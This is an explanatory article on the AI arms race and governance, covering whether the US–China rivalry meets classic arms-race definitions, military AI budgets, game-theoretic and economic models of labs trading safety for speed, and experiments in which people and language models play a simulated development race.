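# The AI arms race and its effect on governance

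## What an arms race is and whether AI is one

"AI arms race" is the common name for the rivalry among companies and governments to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Competitors often resist governance, meaning the laws, standards, treaties, audits and binding company rules that constrain how people build and use AI, by arguing that a rival who ignores these constraints will get ahead. The strength of that argument depends partly on what kind of rivalry this is. Several scholars of military technology deny that "arms race" fits AI at all.

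As of December 2026, the main competitors are the United States, China and the companies based in each. The American frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. At a hearing in May, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the American lead at six to 12 months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that no other state can realistically secure every layer of the technology for itself, so the rest are choosing among forms of dependence. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) questions whether this will last, because defence needs now drive so much innovation outside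 the two leading countries.

### Three contests with one name

Militaries are adopting AI to find targets, steer drones and sift surveillance footage. Companies are competing for customers and to build the most capable model. States want a national advantage in growth and technology as well as arms. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, covers this contest between states, particularly the American and Chinese pursuit of AI that matches human ability in every area.

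It matters which contest a speaker means, because a policy aimed at one may not affect another. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not limit competition for customers, and a rule about testing chatbots before release would not stop an army from automating its targeting. But progress in one contest can help in another, because so much of the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine and noted that recognising and labelling images is much the same task for holiday photos as for video from a military drone. Horowitz reasoned that if armies can take most of what they need from commercial AI, advances will spread quickly and being first will bring a smaller advantage, but if the important military uses need their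 own research, the leader will keep its advantage for longer.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, goes further and calls the AI race largely a business competition. Governments in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. Lewis argues that there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that people can support any story by choosing the right ones.

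### The spending test

Political scientists define the term more strictly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under Wallace's definition, two or more states must raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or give no number, but Scharre found that most of them look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

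Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about comparable strength and entangled policies but did not meet the condition about spending. One estimate put American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. For China, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, could establish only a lower bound, which was probably more than $1.6 billion a year. It found that about 1.9 percent of the public contracts the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy.

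Those figures are now out of date, so the test needs to be repeated, starting with total military spending. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that American spending fell by 7.5 percent in real terms in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. China's rose by 7.4 percent, its largest increase in a decade. From 2016 to 2025, spending grew by about 5.5 percent a year in China and a little over 1 percent a year in the United States. Neither rate is close to Wallace's 10 percent threshold. Germany (24 percent) and Poland (23 percent) far exceeded it in 2025, but they were responding to Russia's war in Ukraine.

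AI's share of the American military budget would rise under the latest request. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, until recently the Department of Defense, sets out a request for $1,450 billion, up 44 percent in a year. About 4 percent of it, $58.5 billion, is for AI and the networks that link commanders across the services. Another $54 billion is for autonomous and remotely operated systems. A year earlier the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. In *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026), the White House compares the overall increase to those just before the Second World War, which comes close to announcing an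 arms race.

Requested money may never be spent, though. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass certain spending, as did $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing infrastructure. The Senate's spending committee later offered the group an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In early December, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work but still hoped to reach the total by other routes, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Without the AI Arsenal, the budget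 line for AI and command networks drops to $12.5 billion, roughly 1 percent of the $1,100 billion regular request. That is fairly close to the 0.7 percent of 2020, although the two figures count different things.

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. The money committed rose from $675 million in the previous batch of contracts to $7.2 billion in the latest. The potential value, a ceiling that the government may never reach, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and 98.9 percent of the latest figure was for defence. The latest batch covers about 30 months, against 20 for the one before, and officials may be writing "AI" into more descriptions, but these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in money committed.

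Wallace's test also requires both sides' spending to surge at the same time, and the evidence for a Chinese surge is thin. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which are good evidence of what the Chinese military wants to buy but poor evidence of what it spends. Judged by traceable spending, military AI does not yet meet the classic definition of an arms race, as Scharre concluded.

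The classic definition may not suit AI, because it counts military budgets and most of the money is elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, against about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants over the 12 years to 2024. Scharre anticipated this objection and replied that adding private money makes the total larger but the word "arms" less apt, since most of that investment is not in weapons. That reply has since become less convincing. In the May hearing, Michael warned senators that Chinese copies of American commercial models, stripped of their safeguards, could serve as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. If defence officials see commercial models that way, a commercial build-up is part of the strategic balance whoever pays for it. In China, public and private money are hard to separate anyway.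 Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-guided funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

For questions of governance, it is more useful to define an arms race more loosely, as a rivalry in which each side builds up faster than it otherwise would because the other does. A lab can drop a safeguard for fear of a competitor even if no defence ministry spends more. The looser definition is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast either side would have gone alone.

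### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to describe military competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard formulation in 1978. Charles Glaser, also a political scientist, later asked why it should be a problem, since making a rival less secure can also deter it. The problem is the rival's response, which may leave both sides poorer and no safer, or may make war itself worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

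The worry with AI is speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what America would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster, "even if they're bad". An army that keeps people in charge of each decision might lose to one that does not, so both automate, and their leaders can then hardly control the wars they fight. Automated trading has caused a similar problem in financial markets, where it has led to sudden crashes. Regulators can impose automatic halts on every trader, but states have no regulator above them to do the same.

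Competition is already putting pressure on governance. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael whether the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was keeping pace with the planned build-up. Michael said the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what the adversary might be able to do.

The other danger Scharre describes is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries skimp on testing to field new systems first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows that rushed testing can lead to deaths, but not how much of the rush in AI comes from competition.

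### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of such a rivalry. In both, A and B each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic logic. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each side is to race while the other holds back:

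| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Now lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2, perhaps because a hastily built system is a danger to its owner too. The result is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare:

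| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, A does best to hold back if B does, and has reason to race only if it fears that B will race. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the 3p from holding back. Even if A trusts B completely, it does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3.

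In a stag hunt, an agreement may need only verification (a way for each party to check that the other is complying), because that supplies the missing trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other side holds back would be enough, because it would reduce the payoff for doing so from 4 to 2. Repeated dealings can have the same effect if a side that cheats loses its partner's future cooperation.

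Much of the disagreement about AI is over that number. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They grant the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions imply greater risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, the payoff of 4 is too high and the game is closer to a stag hunt. Someone who expects the winner to keep both control of the system and the military advantage would keep the payoff at 4.

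### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race and treated both as sources of risk, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the rhetoric, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it meant to lead. But to encourage collaboration, they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

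AI and robotics researchers used the phrase "arms race" in a 2015 open letter to warn against autonomous weapons, but by 2020 the US Air Force's chief of acquisition was using it to warn against falling behind China. Lewis regards most declarations of an arms race as political tools for raising budgets, attacking incumbents or winning support for measures against a perceived risk.

Talk of a race could itself do harm. Scharre suggests that a military that believes it is in a race may field systems before it has finished testing them, and that governments should therefore avoid claiming that there is one. In a stag hunt, talk could also start a race between two states that would both have preferred restraint. If enough speeches persuade A that B is racing, p falls below one half and A starts to race, which gives B good reason to race as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make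 no difference, because both sides would race anyway.

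## Why competitors choose less safety than they would together: the formal models

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt allow only two choices, holding back or racing. Real developers also choose how careful to be, and economists and philosophers have built models in which caution or speed varies by degree. These models show how much a race reduces safety under given assumptions. They contain almost no data about actual labs, so their value lies in showing which assumptions matter.

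### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later modelling papers cite. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety offsets one unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

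A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which is also its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower will therefore undercut the leader whenever s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

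With an advantage D of 0.2 and enmity e of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader tried 0.5, the follower would drop to just under 0.3 and win, because it prefers a roughly 30 percent chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. With e = 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the probability of disaster falls to 60 percent. Doubling the advantage instead would have the same effect. If the teams are equally capable, D is 0 and safety falls to 0, however mild the enmity.

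Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
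|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge generally makes things worse. A team that has no idea where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from each corner it cuts, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. (When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, full information can be safer than private information, but total ignorance is never the more dangerous option.)

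Adding teams also usually raises the probability of disaster, but it lowers it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

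### The prize and the shared hazard

The teams in that model cut corners because they want to win. A lab may also go too fast because other people bear much of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats these as separate forces. The first is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab that arrives earlier takes the prize from another lab. The second is the hazard externality, the risk that one developer's speed creates for everyone else.

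In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent, and each lab chooses only how much to devote to capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower takeoff means more months of danger, but it also gives safety researchers time to learn things that make every later stage less dangerous.

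Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These inputs are illustrative judgments. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that this split is their best choice.

The labs' decisions depend on how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. If a common rule sets one speed for all three labs, a month's delay only postpones profits. Gan puts that cost at 0.25 percent a month, so the delay must cut the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A lab that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points. The chance to take the prize from the other two labs adds another 7.5 points. A racing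 lab therefore waits a month only if that cuts the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would require together.

The difference in outcomes is very large:

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
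| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The full common rule nearly stops capability research, so it would be hard to persuade anyone to accept it. A rule limited to a year's delay reduces risk less than half as much.

Rules on safety spending reduce the risk of catastrophe much less without a common rule on speed. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety but could still choose its speed, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects that the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September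 2026, will not slow the race.

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first, as in the second row of the table, closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates and leaves the contest in place, the probability of catastrophe drops to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize.

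In this model, one lab's restraint achieves little. If a single lab slows to the speed a common rule would set, its two rivals slow only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful that one firm's example will slow the others. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and if one can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab makes a large cut, but they speed up after a small cut if the prize is small enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps. A lab's example can therefore help, but it is an unreliable substitute for a rule.

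The two models give broadly similar results on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people), but in a market with few firms it can also make the result safer, because the firms then have enough resources for both speed and safety. This creates an awkward choice for competition policy, which is usually meant to increase the number of firms.

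Their model also suggests a selfish reason for a company to want regulation. A firm that would prefer a slower race but cannot slow down alone benefits from a rule that also binds its rivals. So, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in a UChicago Harris article (2026), an AI company that calls for industry-wide rules is not necessarily acting out of public spirit.

Gan's most surprising result is that labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. All three would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Extra research by one lab would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as extra research by all three, and would raise the shared hazard by a third as much too. Each lab would therefore weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry.

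Real openness would fall well short of what the model assumes. Labs would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever came out. The model also counts only AI that fails or escapes control as a catastrophe, so it leaves out deliberate misuse of published findings. It therefore gives good support to the claim that secrecy feeds the race, but little support for publishing everything immediately.

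These numbers are not forecasts. Gan inferred the strength of the contest from an assumed racing speed rather than observing it, and for some inputs no strength produces that speed. One such case is a full-speed takeoff that would last less than about 13 months, because the danger per month is then so high that labs avoid more of it by hurrying. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength in this case, the labs race even harder. The other case is a probability of catastrophe at full speed below about 12 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push the labs past the assumed speed.

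The second failure matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5 to 10 percent, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff. At 25 percent, the model still works, but the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, and on average the contest accounts for less than half of that reduction. The 69 months is also not an estimate of the best pace for society, because the common rule serves only the labs' joint interest, not that of customers or anyone else.

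### When danger ends the race

In the models described above, each developer chooses once and cannot react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety work can handle. Once its capability exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this by pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can catch up.

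A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is smaller than this, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms jointly, and restraint does not last.

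A leader gives up more, (1 − g)α, when it slows down against a rival that never does. If λ exceeds this amount, the leader still gains by slowing down, so constant racing cannot be an equilibrium. If λ is between the two values, the firms may either race or pace, much as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.4 produces a race, 0.8 could produce either result, and 1.2 rules out constant racing.

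Firms that care only about profit can therefore be restrained by danger, and faster safety work makes that restraint easier to sustain. But they must start before safety work falls too far behind. After that, the leader keeps racing even when the risk is high, because it would lose years of growth by pausing and its existing systems would stay dangerous throughout the pause.

Restraint is also harder if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains a capability advantage of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the pace during safety work as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress, which the rival can never undo. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives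 only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten it by tracking models inside the companies before release.

This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, because the teams in their model have no agreement to keep and no later move in which to respond to cheating. Those teams learn only how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to enforce restraint. Revealing how close a rival is may therefore make the race worse before an agreement exists, but an agreement, once made, may depend on that information.

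### Whether the incentives reward racing

Every model above depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing to a rival. Some writers think most discussion of an AI race gets this comparison wrong.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) gives a simple example. Building AI costs a side 1, and if either side builds, there is some chance of a disaster that costs both sides 10. If there is no disaster, a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. If the other side abstains, building is worth −1 on average and abstaining 0. If the other side builds, building is worth −6 and abstaining −10. Below a 45 percent chance of disaster, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, and above 90 percent, abstaining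 is.

Grace made up the numbers, and changing them changes the thresholds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates by how much. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be 50 percent. One commenter objected that decision-makers may value winning very highly, since AI might save them from dying of old age.

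*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the harshest version of the model, a state values a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a loss of control at −C. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives its AI a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers.

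For two equally capable states in a fairly predictable race, the formulas imply that each will race whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6, and pause whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. In between, they are in a stag hunt. When the winner is harder to predict, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

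Armstrong and colleagues' model gives similar results with similar values. A C of 4 corresponds to an enmity of only 0.2, at which a leader ahead by 0.2 can choose complete safety. The grim results for an enmity of 1 apply to teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster.

But one state's lead can undermine a moratorium. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2 in the fairly predictable race and C is 3. The leader does best to pause. The other state does best to race, since this raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. If the two were level, the same C would allow a stable joint pause. People who argue that the United States can safely stop because it is ahead need to address this case.

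When both states "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them still goes on to win, but safely, so the pause is closer to a delay for safety than to a permanent ban. They argue that states increasingly see a high C, and they point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that worry has spread, but not that any government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium at present. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

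Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow a race once it is under way. Suppose AGI is worth 3 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, deploying costs 1, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 10. Going first is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or −0.6. Letting the rival go first is worth −2, because the catastrophe hits both sides whoever causes it. If each side would lose 100 instead, the values are −18.6 and −20. Going first is better by 1.4 in both cases, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whoever deploys first.

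Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which a side deploys despite expecting a loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more of the deployments that are still better for a side than a rival's carry an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar when a market has too many firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that, since a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

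Concern about safety can even make a developer race harder, because the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it gains by beating a rival it considers less safe. If a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, a catastrophe with a loss of 10 adds 1 to the advantage of going first, and one with a loss of 100 adds 10.

The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same odds. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0, and a side that expected −0.6 from going first would wait. Replying to a RAND model in which a severe enough catastrophe makes cooperation stable, Tan acknowledges that the model describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer even against a rival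 that races, because in their model a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. The disagreement is mostly about whether one side's restraint can change what happens, which algebra cannot settle.

Sharing the prize would help even under Tan's assumptions. If the second side were guaranteed 40 percent of the prize in the first example, going first would be worth −1.56 and going second −1.04, so neither side would want to go first. Tan also proposes that developers deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

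Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether racing is in the racers' interest, which Tan takes for granted. The fact that they are racing does not show that it is. Grace imagines chess champions who mistakenly play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Cities might likewise compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing a neighbour do it would be a poor reason to join in. Companies and governments use the need to win to justify putting other people at risk and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Grace argues that these justifications work only if the incentives reward speed.

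This does not refute Tan, because a rival that races by mistake is as dangerous as one that races for good reasons. But it does change the remedy, since evidence about the danger might persuade a mistaken rival to stop, whereas a rival that gains from racing needs different incentives.

In an essay for TIME, Grace lists factors that determine whether rushing is worthwhile, including how much safety a slower pace adds and how far one side's safety work protects everyone. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the second factor, since the losers' precautions have no effect in their model. Grace's 2022 essay includes an example in which that factor determines the best choice. The rival puts all its effort into capability, and a side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but half of that side's safety work carries over to the rival's AI. Even if an unsafe AI has only a 7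 percent chance of causing doom and the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, the best selfish choice is to put everything into safety and lose.

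## Evidence that competition makes developers less careful

The formal models predict that a close rival makes a developer less careful. Nobody can observe how careful a real lab would have been without rivals, so researchers have looked for the effect in games played for money and in a scientific field where they can measure the quality of the work. The labs have also written down some of what they might do if a rival cut corners.

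### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

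In each round, two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If one chose safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6. Most of the money was in the final prize of 100 points, worth £2, which went to whoever had travelled furthest. Players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had made unsafe moves risked a setback at the end that would make them lose everything. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every move had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

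For a race of nine rounds, these rules give the following average earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | One unsafe move against always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, there is no real dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, two reckless players both do very badly. But in all three groups, a player can easily exploit a rival who always plays safe, because a single unsafe move is enough to win and adds little risk.

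Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people, 44 percent of them from South Africa. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The experimenters had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and added the 10 percent group later. They expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and people who liked gambling to play unsafe more often, but found neither effect.

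The theory also predicted people's behavior poorly. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that its main predictions were 99, 98 and 2 percent unsafe play for the three groups. To get close to what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the pull of higher-earning strategies 200 times weaker and add more random switching between strategies.

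The rival's last move predicted people's choices. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 45 percent chance of playing unsafe to 66 percent. An unsafe first move was also associated with somewhat more unsafe play later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, a lead of one step reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play. Players who are behind also have a reason to be reckless besides catching up. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for unsafe moves at no risk. An AI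 lab that is behind doesn't have this protection if its own system goes wrong.

All these findings about rivals and position came from analyses the experimenters chose after their planned tests had failed. The experimenters warn that the links may not be causal, since each choice in the race depends on everything that happened before it.

A larger problem is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Nobody developed the technology alone, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. It can show how competitors respond to each other, and it gives reasonable support to the idea that recklessness spreads between them. It may not spread the same way between companies, which have lawyers, investors and safety staff, and far more than £2 at stake. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game leaves out the hazard externality, which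 is a large part of the case for worrying about a race.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported on language models playing this game against copies of themselves. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

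Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5-nano used three of them 95 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is closer to the theory than anything people did.

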